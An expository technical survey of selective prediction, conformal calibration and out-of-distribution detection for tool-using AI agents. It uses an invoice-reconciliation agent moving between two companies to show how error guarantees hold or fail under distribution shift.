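# Selective prediction and abstention guarantees under distribution shift for multi-step actions

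## What it means for an acting system to abstain with a guarantee

Selective prediction is the part of machine learning that deals with systems that may decline to answer, such as a cheque reader that passes smudged cheques to a clerk. Research on the idea goes back to the 1950s work of Chow, who derived the best rule for rejecting inputs when the penalties for an error and for a rejection are known. In this field, a guarantee is a proved upper limit on an error rate. Most such proofs assume that the inputs a system meets in use resemble the labelled examples used to set its rejection rule. Any departure from that resemblance is called a distribution shift.

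Abstention guarantees are harder to provide for systems that act than for systems that only predict, because an action changes what the system sees next, a wrong action may be impossible to undo, and often nobody records whether the action was right.

Suppose a company uses an agent to reconcile its invoices. The agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop. In one run of about 50 tool calls, it opens invoices, looks up purchase orders, checks delivery records, posts entries to the ledger and schedules payments. Its developers calibrate it on several hundred past runs at Company A, where accountants have marked each call right or wrong. They then install it at Company B, which has different suppliers and a different accounting system, and where no accountant marks the calls. The problem is to determine what can still be guaranteed about the agent's errors at Company B.

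### The agent that stops and the monitor that declines to judge

The simplest way to let an agent abstain is to give it one more action. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) added a "quit" action that ends the task and tested it on 12 language models in 144 simulated tasks. When the prompt ordered the model to quit whenever it could not rule out harm, safety scores rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Under this prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and Llama 3.1 8B quit none. The prompt's effect on abstention therefore varies widely between models, and it guarantees no limit on the error rate in the tasks that the agent does not quit.

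A monitor is a separate program that judges the agent's proposed actions before they take effect, and it too may abstain. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built one for shell commands that checks, among other things, whether each option in a command appears in the tool's help text. It could not extract a list of options for about 9% of the tools, and for those it abstains, so the command runs. A monitor that abstains may therefore let a payment go out, whereas an invoice agent that abstains leaves the ledger unchanged. A monitor can also pass on doubtful cases. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a language model that compares two texts gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough, and a cascade of other judge models can handle the rest.

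A monitor's errors are wrong verdicts, so a guarantee on its errors doesn't cover the calls it abstains on. Suppose it rules correctly on 40 of the invoice agent's 50 calls and abstains on the other ten. It has made no errors, but if the system admits calls by default, a wrong payment among those ten still goes through.

An acting system has options between stopping the run and letting every call through. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer between the agent and its tools that chooses, for each proposed call, among direct execution, verification, a sandbox trial, a clarifying question, human approval and abstention. Only direct execution counts as acceptance in the paper's error bound, which seems the sensible convention.

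### Coverage and two error rates

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective predictor as a pair $(f,g)$. The predictor $f$ gives an answer for each input $X$. The selection function $g$ equals 1 if the system accepts the input and 0 if it abstains. With $Y$ for the correct answer, three quantities describe the pair:

$$\text{coverage:}\quad \phi=\Pr[g(X)=1]$$

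$$\text{selective risk:}\quad R=\Pr[f(X)\neq Y \mid g(X)=1]$$

$$\text{accepted-error rate:}\quad A=\Pr[f(X)\neq Y \text{ and } g(X)=1]=\phi R$$

For the invoice agent, $X$ is everything it has seen up to a given call, $f(X)$ is the call it proposes, and "wrong" means a competent accountant would not have made that call.

The last two quantities have the same numerator but different denominators. Suppose a payment agent receives 1,000 requests, accepts 10, and sends 5 of those payments to the wrong account. Its accepted-error rate is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, while its selective risk is 5 in 10, or 50%. The developer could truthfully advertise "accepted errors below 1%" even though half of the payments the agent made went to the wrong account.

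Since $R=A/\phi$, a bound on the accepted-error rate $A$ limits the selective risk $R$ only if coverage $\phi$ also has a lower bound. If $A$ is at most 1% and coverage is at least 50%, then $R$ is at most 2%. If coverage drops to 2% after the move to Company B, the same bound on $A$ allows an $R$ of 50%. Anyone at Company B can measure coverage without labels by counting how often the agent acts.

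One reason to bound the accepted-error rate, $A$, is that it can be added across the stages of a system. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain of models in which a cheap model answers if it is confident and otherwise passes the query on. At most one stage accepts any given query, so the stages' shares of accepted errors sum exactly to the system's total, and an operator can split an error budget among them. Error rates conditional on acceptance do not sum this way. The other reason is mathematical convenience, since some of the standard proofs need a quantity that moves in only one direction as the confidence threshold rises. Raising the threshold removes inputs from the accepted set, so $A$ can only fall or stay the same, but $R$, the error rate conditional on acceptance, can rise if the system had the removed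 inputs right.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the accepted-error rate "generalized risk" and recommend it for comparing systems across all possible thresholds. They keep selective risk for telling a patient how far to trust a diagnosis that the system has already accepted. Selective risk is also the right measure for a supplier waiting for a payment that the agent has just released.

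Both rates count a failed search the same as a failed bank transfer. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the right-or-wrong count with a loss between 0 and 1, the product of failure and consequence. The definitions stay the same, but a "risk of 1%" no longer means one error in a hundred.

### Runs, policies and stopping times

A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one run. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of each trajectory, so the same agent produces a different distribution of trajectories at Company B even though its parameters are unchanged.

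A stopping time is a rule for when to halt that uses only what has happened so far, so that at each moment one knows whether to stop or go on (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*). "Halt at the first payment above €10,000 without a purchase order" is a stopping time, but "halt just before the first wrong posting" is one only if someone can recognise a wrong posting in advance.

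*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) combines the two notions in a selective policy $(\pi,\tau)$, which consists of a policy $\pi$ and a stopping time $\tau$. In a run of at most $H$ steps, $\tau=h$ means that the agent halts at step $h$ after seeing the current state and before choosing an action, and $\tau=H+1$ means that it finishes. This is the sequential counterpart of $(f,g)$, except that each decision affects later steps. A cheque reader that rejects one cheque can still read the next, but an agent that halts at call 12 also gives up calls 13 to 50. If the agent continues, call 12 helps determine what call 13 looks like.

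### Exchangeability

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from the ranks of scores on held-out labelled cases. Its guarantee holds only if the new case is as likely as any old one to occupy any given rank. This follows from exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the cases stays the same under every reordering.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable values can be dependent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of two binary values that are (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each and (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. Swapping the two values leaves their joint distribution unchanged, yet learning that the first is 0 raises the probability that the second is 1 from 1/2 to 3/4.

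The calls inside one invoice run are not exchangeable, because lookups come before postings and call 30 depends on what call 29 returned. The usual solution is to treat the whole run as the unit. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves a theorem that requires exchangeability only across complete trajectories and lets the actions within each one depend on each other in any way. Zhang and colleagues need full independence for their bound, so they keep one randomly chosen step from each calibration run. Both approaches require a lot of data. If the accountants at Company A marked 500 runs of 50 calls each, their 25,000 marked calls would provide only 500 cases.

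And neither helps with the move. Runs at Company A may be exchangeable with each other without being exchangeable with runs at Company B.

### Kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Company B receives more construction invoices and fewer software subscriptions than Company A, but a given invoice calls for the same entry at either company. Correct answers can also change, which is called concept shift. For example, Company A books a software licence as an expense, while Company B books it as an asset. The document is identical in both cases, so the agent can't detect the change from the documents alone.

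The distinction between these cases is not always well defined. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of a change in correct answers fails where old and new inputs do not overlap. If Company A never received a customs invoice, its data contain no fact about how it would have booked one, so the claim that the answer has stayed the same is neither true nor false. They instead pair each new input with nearby old ones and compare the answers, which requires labels for both and a sensible measure of nearness.

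Sometimes the right answer is not one the system can give. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) counts these cases separately, since a classifier that can only choose among known labels is certain to get them wrong. An agent faces the same problem when an invoice needs a tool it does not have. The paper also redefines coverage and selective risk as averages over the shifted distribution. The formulas are the same, but a selective risk of 1% at Company A implies nothing by itself about the selective risk at Company B.

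Agents also face shifts in dynamics, where the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. For example, the "post" call creates a draft for review at Company A, but at Company B it posts the entry and triggers the payment. Goel and colleagues define their setting by this kind of shift, with two environments that share states, actions and costs but differ in how one state follows another.

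Finally, the system may cause the shift. *Performative Prediction* (2020) formalized this effect, using the example of a bank whose credit predictions influence who defaults. This category describes the source of a shift, which can take any of the forms above. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a hospital triage system that alters which patients arrive, which is a covariate shift as long as the link between symptoms and illness stays the same. Outside causes usually change at the same time, so *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models both sources together, with a weight for their relative strength. At Company B, suppliers might notice that small invoices go through unchecked and start splitting large ones.

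Changing the abstention rule can itself cause distribution shift. If the rule only halts runs, everything before the halt is what would have happened without the rule, so old recordings remain usable. If the agent instead skips a doubtful call and continues, later calls may start from states that aren't in the recordings.

### Forms of guarantee

For a target error rate of $\alpha$, the weakest common guarantee is that the expected error is at most $\alpha$, averaged over both the calibration data and the future input. Sun and colleagues prove a bound of this form, often called marginal. But Company A draws only one calibration set, which may give an error rate above $\alpha$. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how much coverage varies between calibration sets for conformal prediction sets, which are sets of candidate answers built to contain the right one with probability $1-\alpha$.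 With independent data and no tied scores, the coverage from a given set of $n$ calibration cases follows a Beta distribution with mean $1-\alpha$ (up to rounding) and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. At a 90% coverage target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and just under 1 with 999.

A stronger form holds with high probability over the calibration set. Geifman and El-Yaniv require

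$$\Pr_{S}\{R>r^*\}<\delta,$$

where $S$ is the labelled sample, $r^*$ the tolerated selective risk and $\delta$ the chance of having drawn a misleading sample. The extra assurance costs data. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 40,000 calibration records were too few to certify any harm-weighted risk limit below 1.4%, although the true selective risk of the unrestricted policy was 0.48%.

Another kind of guarantee applies to the long-run average error rate, which approaches $\alpha$ over a long enough sequence of uses. It can hold without exchangeability because the system adjusts its threshold as it learns of its mistakes, which requires feedback. But it does little to limit errors in any particular week. If Company B makes 1,000 payments with a 5% error target, all 50 errors could fall in the first few days.

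The remaining form holds at every moment of one run. It answers a familiar problem with repeated checking: if an auditor applied a separate 5% significance test to each of 50 calls, with independent results, a faultless run would set off at least one alarm 92% of the time. Ramdas and colleagues explain the cure through betting. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the agent's error rate is acceptable, at odds that would be fair or worse if the hypothesis were true. The auditor's wealth $M_t$ is then an e-process, a running measure of evidence, and Ville's inequality, a central tool in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), gives

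$$\Pr[\text{there is a } t \text{ with } M_t\ge 1/\alpha]\le\alpha.$$

So the auditor may look after every call and halt when the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever halting an acceptable run. This bound covers only false alarms. Whether and how soon the auditor catches a bad run depends on how good the bets are, and a bet on errors can be settled only when someone reveals whether the call was wrong.

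### Questions to put to any guarantee

Imagine that the invoice agent comes with the statement "less than 1% error, with 95% confidence".

Abstention guarantees can bound different kinds of error. A guarantee might bound selective risk or the accepted-error rate. It might apply to wrong calls or to runs with at least one wrong call, and the errors might be counted equally or weighted by harm. For a monitor, the errors might be wrong verdicts.

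The figure depends on the population it covers, and it may be an average over all accepted calls at Company A. Zhang and colleagues point out that their own bound covers the accepted set as a whole, and that a subset selected from it can contain a disproportionate share of the costly mistakes. Payments are such a subset. The 95% also depends on a population, usually repeated draws of the calibration set.

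An abstention guarantee depends on assumptions, and those in current use include exchangeable runs, independent runs, a shift only in the covariates, and a known family of policies that contains a correct one. Some of these can be tested with data from Company B, but others, such as the assumption that correct answers are unchanged, cannot be tested without labels from there.

Methods also differ in the data they need from the new company. Some need labeled outcomes, some need only unlabeled inputs (PQ learning is the main example), and Goel and colleagues use recordings of the states an expert passes through there, without the expert's actions. A proof may also bound a quantity that an operator cannot observe. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) bounds the probability that at least one step in a run has a prediction set that misses the true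 label. Computing that quantity requires the true labels, which a deployed agent does not have.

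## Setting a confidence threshold on labelled examples

With a few hundred calls marked right or wrong, Company A can attach an error guarantee to almost any model, without retraining it or having access to its parameters. The company gives each proposed call a confidence score, accepts the calls that score above a threshold, and uses the marked calls to choose the threshold. Only the order of the scores matters, so they can be poor estimates of the chance that a call is right. If the scores were random numbers, the procedure would usually find, correctly, that no threshold meets the target error rate. The guarantee holds for finite samples, whether the company has 300 marked calls or 30,000, but it requires the calls met in use to come from the same source as the marked ones.

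### Chow's rule

The threshold goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost when the machine may reject a character. Write $c_e$ for the cost of an error, $c_r$ for the cost of abstaining, and $r(x)$ for the probability that the system's best answer to input $x$ is wrong. The average cost of a selection function $g$ is then

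$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_e\,r(X)\,g(X)+c_r\,(1-g(X))\big].$$

The choice for one input does not affect the cost of any other, so the best rule takes the cheaper option each time. It accepts $x$ when $c_e\,r(x)<c_r$, or

$$r(x)<\frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

If a wrong posting costs €200 to find and reverse, and an accountant's review costs €4, the agent should post only when its chance of error is below 2%.

Often nobody can estimate the cost of an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that a threshold on $r(x)$ is still optimal for a user who caps selective risk and wants the most coverage, or who fixes coverage and wants the least selective risk. Under a cap, the threshold is usually higher than the cap, because selective risk is an average over accepted inputs and the safe ones lower it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calls have a 0.5% chance of error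 and the other 100 have a 5% chance. Accepting all of them gives 9.5 expected errors, or 0.95%, which satisfies a 1% cap. Under the cost rule above, the 100 riskier calls would have gone to an accountant.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone. If the system raises its tolerated error probability slightly above $t$, the newly accepted inputs are wrong with probability $t$. The accepted-error rate therefore grows by $t$ times the drop in rejections, and summing these steps from zero gives the total without any labels. But this works only if $r(x)$ is exact, and Heng and Soh (2025) note in *Know When to Abstain* that modern neural classifiers tend to be poorly calibrated, so answers with a stated confidence of 95% may not be right 95% of the time. They also show that a score can be optimal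 at every coverage level without exact probabilities, as long as it ranks inputs by how much more likely they are among the classifier's correct answers than among its wrong ones. Choosing a cutoff in that ranking still requires labels.

### Answering only where no error is possible

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the lowest selective risk a learner can achieve at each level of coverage, which they called the risk-coverage trade-off. The trade-off ranges from a system that answers everything to one that must never err, and they worked out how much the error-free system can still answer.

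Their setting is noise-free: a known class $F$ of candidate rules contains one that labels every input correctly. The learner keeps every rule in the class that fits all $m$ labelled examples, and this set of survivors is the version space. It answers an input only when the survivors agree. Since the correct rule is one of them, a unanimous answer is always right. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy that ensures zero error can answer more, and that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the coverage is at least

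$$1-\frac{1}{m}\left(|F|\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With 1,000 candidate rules, 10,000 examples and $\delta=5\%$, the learner answers at least 93% of inputs. With 500 examples, the formula gives a negative lower bound, so there is no guarantee.

Coverage can be much worse for infinite classes. For example, the inputs might lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight line between them as the correct rule. The region where all surviving lines agree on a label lies inside a polygon with its corners on one arc, and such a polygon touches the arc only at the corners. A fresh input therefore falls outside the region with probability one, so the learner abstains on everything, however large the sample. Coverage may be better on real data. El-Yaniv and Wiener obtain a useful coverage guarantee for linear rules when the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian)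 clouds.

The zero-error property does not depend on where the inputs come from, and only the coverage bound needs independent draws from one distribution. A move to Company B could make such a learner abstain more often, but it could not cause an error as long as one rule in the class is correct at both companies. Few people would accept that assumption for a language-model agent. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops it, and the resulting learner matches the best rule in the class on the inputs it accepts, though that rule may itself be wrong.

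### The guaranteed-risk algorithm

Geifman and El-Yaniv dropped the requirement of zero error, which let them start from any trained classifier. The user supplies a confidence score, a target risk $r^*$, a failure probability $\delta$ and $m$ labelled cases. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle case as a trial threshold. Count the $n$ cases that pass it and the $k$ errors among them.
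3. Find the error rate $b$ at which $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ cases would be a rare piece of luck, by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}.$$

4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, there is room for more coverage, so move the threshold halfway down the remaining cases. Otherwise move it halfway up.
5. After $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound $b$.

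The left side in step 3 is a binomial tail. Dividing by $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ on the right corrects for multiple tests, since each round adds another chance that a lucky sample gives a misleading result. The last threshold can have a bound above the target, so the user should check the bound before relying on that threshold.

Suppose Company A draws one call at random from each of its 500 marked runs and has fixed a single threshold in advance. Of the 500 calls, 300 pass, and the accountants found no error among them. There was no search, so the full $\delta=5\%$ is available, and with $k=0$ the equation becomes

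$$(1-b)^{300}=0.05,\qquad b=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

Company A can state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is below 1% per call, but this bound does not apply to a run of 50 calls as a whole. One error among the 300 labelled examples would have raised the bound to about 1.6%. If the company had searched for the threshold over nine rounds, the correction for those rounds would have raised the bound to 1.7% even with no errors.

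Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the images. They used about 5,000 labelled cases and $\delta=0.1\%$. With a target error rate of 1%, the selective classifier classified 78.6% of the separate test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it classified 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong. The guarantee therefore reduced coverage very little beyond what the target itself required.

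The proof uses the resemblance between old and new data in step 3. Given that $n$ cases passed the threshold, it treats them as $n$ independent draws from the inputs that the system will accept in future, each wrong with probability $R$. The error count is binomial only under this assumption. The proof also adds up failure probabilities over the rounds as if the thresholds had been fixed beforehand, although every threshold after the first depends on the errors counted in earlier rounds. A cautious user would divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds the search could reach. With 5,000 cases and $\delta=5\%$, this roughly doubles the number of error-free accepted cases needed to certify an error rate of at most 1%, from 554 to 1,146.

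### Split conformal prediction and its sets

Split conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers instead of abstaining. It needs a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when answer $y$ is unusual for input $x$. The user computes the score of the correct answer in each of $n$ calibration cases and takes the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score as the cutoff. For a new input, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the cutoff.

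With 99 cases and $\alpha=10\%$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. The proof assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. The score of its correct answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks (ties aside), so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer.

One way to abstain is to act only when the set holds exactly one answer, but 90% set coverage does not make those single answers 90% reliable. Suppose 900 of 1,000 inputs get sets of several answers that include the correct one, and the other 100 get a single wrong answer. Set coverage is 90%, but the selective risk is 100% because the system acts only on the 100 wrong answers. The guarantee does limit the accepted-error rate to $A\le\alpha$, because every accepted error is an input whose set missed the correct answer. But when $\alpha$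 is 10% and only 10% of inputs are accepted, that limit still allows every accepted answer to be wrong.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missed sets to any bounded loss that can only fall as a threshold $\lambda$ rises. For abstention, let $L_i(\lambda)$ equal 1 if the system accepts case $i$ at threshold $\lambda$ and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is the accepted-error rate. The procedure picks the lowest $\lambda$ for which

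$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+1\right)\le\alpha.$$

The added 1 stands for the new case, which the procedure counts as an error in advance. With 500 cases and $\alpha=1\%$, the threshold can allow up to four errors, since 5/501 is just under 1%. With fewer than 99 cases, no threshold satisfies the formula at this $\alpha$, so the system must abstain on everything.

The proof of the bound uses a second threshold $\lambda'$, the lowest at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases, including the new one, is at most $\alpha$. The actual procedure substitutes the largest possible loss for the new case's unknown loss, so its threshold is at least as strict as $\lambda'$ and its loss is no larger. The order of the $n+1$ cases does not affect $\lambda'$, and under exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at $\lambda'$ therefore equals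 their average loss, which is at most $\alpha$.

The guarantee bounds an average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps. They used 1,000 calibration images and set a 10% target for the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%.

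Selective risk does not fit the scheme because its loss can rise with the threshold. The requirement $R\le\alpha$ becomes a condition on an average if we assign a loss of $1-\alpha$ to each accepted error, $-\alpha$ to each accepted correct answer and 0 to each abstention, and require the mean loss to be at most zero. A higher threshold may then reject a correct answer and raise its loss from $-\alpha$ to 0. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their procedure can miss its target by almost any amount when losses behave this way. Their repair replaces each loss with the largest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. For selective risk, some stricter threshold rejects every correct answer, so the negative losses all become 0 and the procedure can meet the condition only by abstaining on everything.

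*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair, which corrects each case's loss, with a gentler one that corrects the average loss curve. The gentler repair has a guarantee only in the limit of infinite data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies instead on stability, meaning how little the chosen parameters move when one calibration case is removed. It proves that this movement shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/(n+1)$ for parameters fitted with a standard penalty on their size.

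### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test, so it works whether the risk rises or falls from one threshold to the next. The user lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds $\alpha$. For selective risk, the p-value can be the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed among the accepted cases if the risk were exactly $\alpha$. A small p-value certifies the threshold. With 300 accepted cases and $\alpha=1\%$, the p-value is $0.99^{300}\approx0.049$ if there are no errors and about 0.20 if there is one. These p-values use the same binomial count as the guaranteed-risk algorithm, so they also assume independent draws from one distribution.

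The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple tests, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds and $\delta = 5\%$, each threshold needs a p-value of at most 1%. If the target error rate is 1%, that requires 459 error-free cases.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds. The user chooses the order of the thresholds in advance, tests each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. To issue any false certificate, the procedure must first pass the earliest unsafe threshold in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This argument fails if testing continues after a failure. A sequence that starts at the strictest threshold may certify nothing, because that threshold may accept only 20 calls, and even if all 20 are right, the p-value is 0.82 and the procedure stops.

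### Language models that decline to answer

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the binomial bound to question answering. The system samples ten responses to each question and answers when their semantic entropy, a measure of how much they differ in meaning, is low enough. The paper tests seven models on two sets of questions, repeating each test on 100 random splits into calibration and test data. The table gives results for four models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, with a target of 5% errors among answered questions. The middle columns are averages over the splits in which the method found a threshold.

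| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Error rate among answered | Share answered | Splits with no valid threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 0 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24% | 4.0% | 17.6% | 34 of 100 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 86 of 100 |

Qwen2.5-3B makes fewer errors overall than Llama 3.1 8B but can answer less than half as many questions under the same target error rate, so its semantic entropy must be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Vicuna-13B, the average error rate in the 14 splits that produced a threshold was above the target. The theorem allows this because a refusal to certify counts as a success. When certification is rare, the calibration samples that lead to it are likely to be ones that understate the error rate by chance.

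The experiments also depart from the theorem. Dong and Shinnou prove their bound for a preset list of $K$ thresholds, each tested at $\delta/K$. The algorithm they ran scans every score in the calibration data at the full $\delta$ and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. They describe this as fixed-sequence testing, but the scan does not stop at the first failure. If it did, it would end at the first score, because one accepted answer is too few to certify a threshold. The measured error rates are mostly below target, which is encouraging, but this is evidence from two benchmarks and does not follow from the proof. The theorem also assumes exchangeability, while the binomial step requires independence.

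In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fix the share of questions to answer and then use Bayes' rule to derive a lower bound on the share of those answers that are correct. For example, if a model is right on 60% of all questions, answers half of all questions, and keeps 70% of its correct answers, then $0.7\times0.6/0.5=84\%$ of the answers it gives are correct. They rank the questions by the model's confidence, adjusted by how strongly its stored knowledge shapes its internal representation of the query. Averaged over six datasets, 75.0% of the answers given were correct, the best result among the methods they compared.

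The bound depends on the model's true accuracy, but Xu and colleagues substitute the accuracy on the calibration sample, citing exchangeability. Exchangeability makes the two equal on average, but they can differ in the one sample a developer has. With 100 calibration questions and a true accuracy of 60%, the sample accuracy has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and a sample with unusually high accuracy makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. An upper confidence bound like the one Geifman and El-Yaniv use would account for this sampling error.

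### A shift that leaves confidence high

Suppose the invoice agent handles two invoice layouts. Some invoices list tax on a separate line, and the agent always posts these correctly. Others include tax in every price, and the agent always adds the tax a second time. Its confidence is 0.97 in both cases, above the threshold of 0.95, so it accepts both.

At Company A, 0.2% of the accepted calls involve tax-inclusive invoices, so a sample of 300 accepted calls contains no errors with probability $0.998^{300}\approx55\%$. If the sample has no errors, Company A certifies a selective risk below 1%, which is correct because the actual risk is 0.2%.

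At Company B, 30% of the accepted calls involve tax-inclusive invoices, so the selective risk is 30%. This is a pure covariate shift, since only the mix of invoices has changed. The agent's confidence scores and coverage are the same as before, so an operator monitoring them would see nothing unusual.

Each proof fails at the step that assumes new cases resemble the labelled ones. The binomial bound applies to accepted calls that are wrong 0.2% of the time, but the new ones are wrong 30% of the time. The conformal argument assumes the new case is equally likely to be any member of the collection, and it is now far more likely to be one of the tax-inclusive invoices. More labels from Company A would not help, because even with a million of them the bound would settle just above 0.2%, far below the new error rate.

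The shift in this example is milder than many real ones, which often also make confidence scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. If Company B could estimate how its mix of invoices differs from Company A's, weighted conformal methods could correct the threshold. A check on the inputs could also detect the shift, because the invoices look different even though the confidence scores are unchanged.

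## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The agent that adds tax twice is as confident on tax-inclusive invoices as on others, so no confidence threshold can separate the two kinds of invoice. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead scores each input by how closely it resembles the training data, and the system abstains when the score is too low.

Company A can train the detector on ordinary inputs alone, without a single recorded mistake. This matters because a good agent makes few mistakes, and the ones Company B will suffer may never have happened at Company A. A detector can also reject inputs for which a model's confidence is meaningless. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs must divide 100% between those two labels even for a photograph of an airplane, so it might assign 98% to "dog".

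### How the main scores work

A neural classifier turns an input $x$ into a list of internal numbers $\phi(x)$, called features. From these it computes one number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, which the softmax function converts into probabilities $p_c=e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. In every formula below, a higher score means a more familiar input.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the energy score is a close relative:

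$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_c p_c(x),\qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_c e^{z_c(x)}.$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 12 and 4 give a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 99.97%, and so do logits of 5 and −3. Their energy scores are about 12 and 5. Familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits, so the energy score can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs that have the same MSP.

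Mahalanobis distance uses the features. The developer computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures distance in units of normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 adds 0.09 to the squared distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 10, but 36 for one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

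Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Its score is $-\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_{(k)})\rVert$, where $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training example. The choice of $k$ can determine whether an input is flagged. Suppose Company A stores 25,000 calls, of which 50 involve tax-inclusive invoices. With $k=10$, a new tax-inclusive call has ten close neighbours and passes. With $k=100$, the hundredth neighbour has the other layout, so the score drops and the detector may flag the call.

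A density model needs no classifier. It fits a probability density $p$ to the training inputs and uses $\log p(x)$ as the score.

### Measures and current results

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr[s(X_{\text{in}})>s(X_{\text{out}})]+\tfrac12\Pr[s(X_{\text{in}})=s(X_{\text{out}})].$$

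Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Since a working system needs a threshold, researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95). They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. "Positive" means familiar here, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector misses.

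OpenOOD, the standard benchmark suite, divides unfamiliar images into near ones, which resemble the known classes, and far ones, which do not. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also built a harder test from 655 of ImageNet's own validation images that expert annotators could assign to a specific class outside the 1,000. One of these, labelled an electric ray in ImageNet, shows a small fish called a Denison barb. The table gives the best detector's results on each dataset for EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier they tested.

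| Unfamiliar images | OpenOOD group | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | far | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Textures | far | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| NINCO | near | 16.9% | 96.7% |
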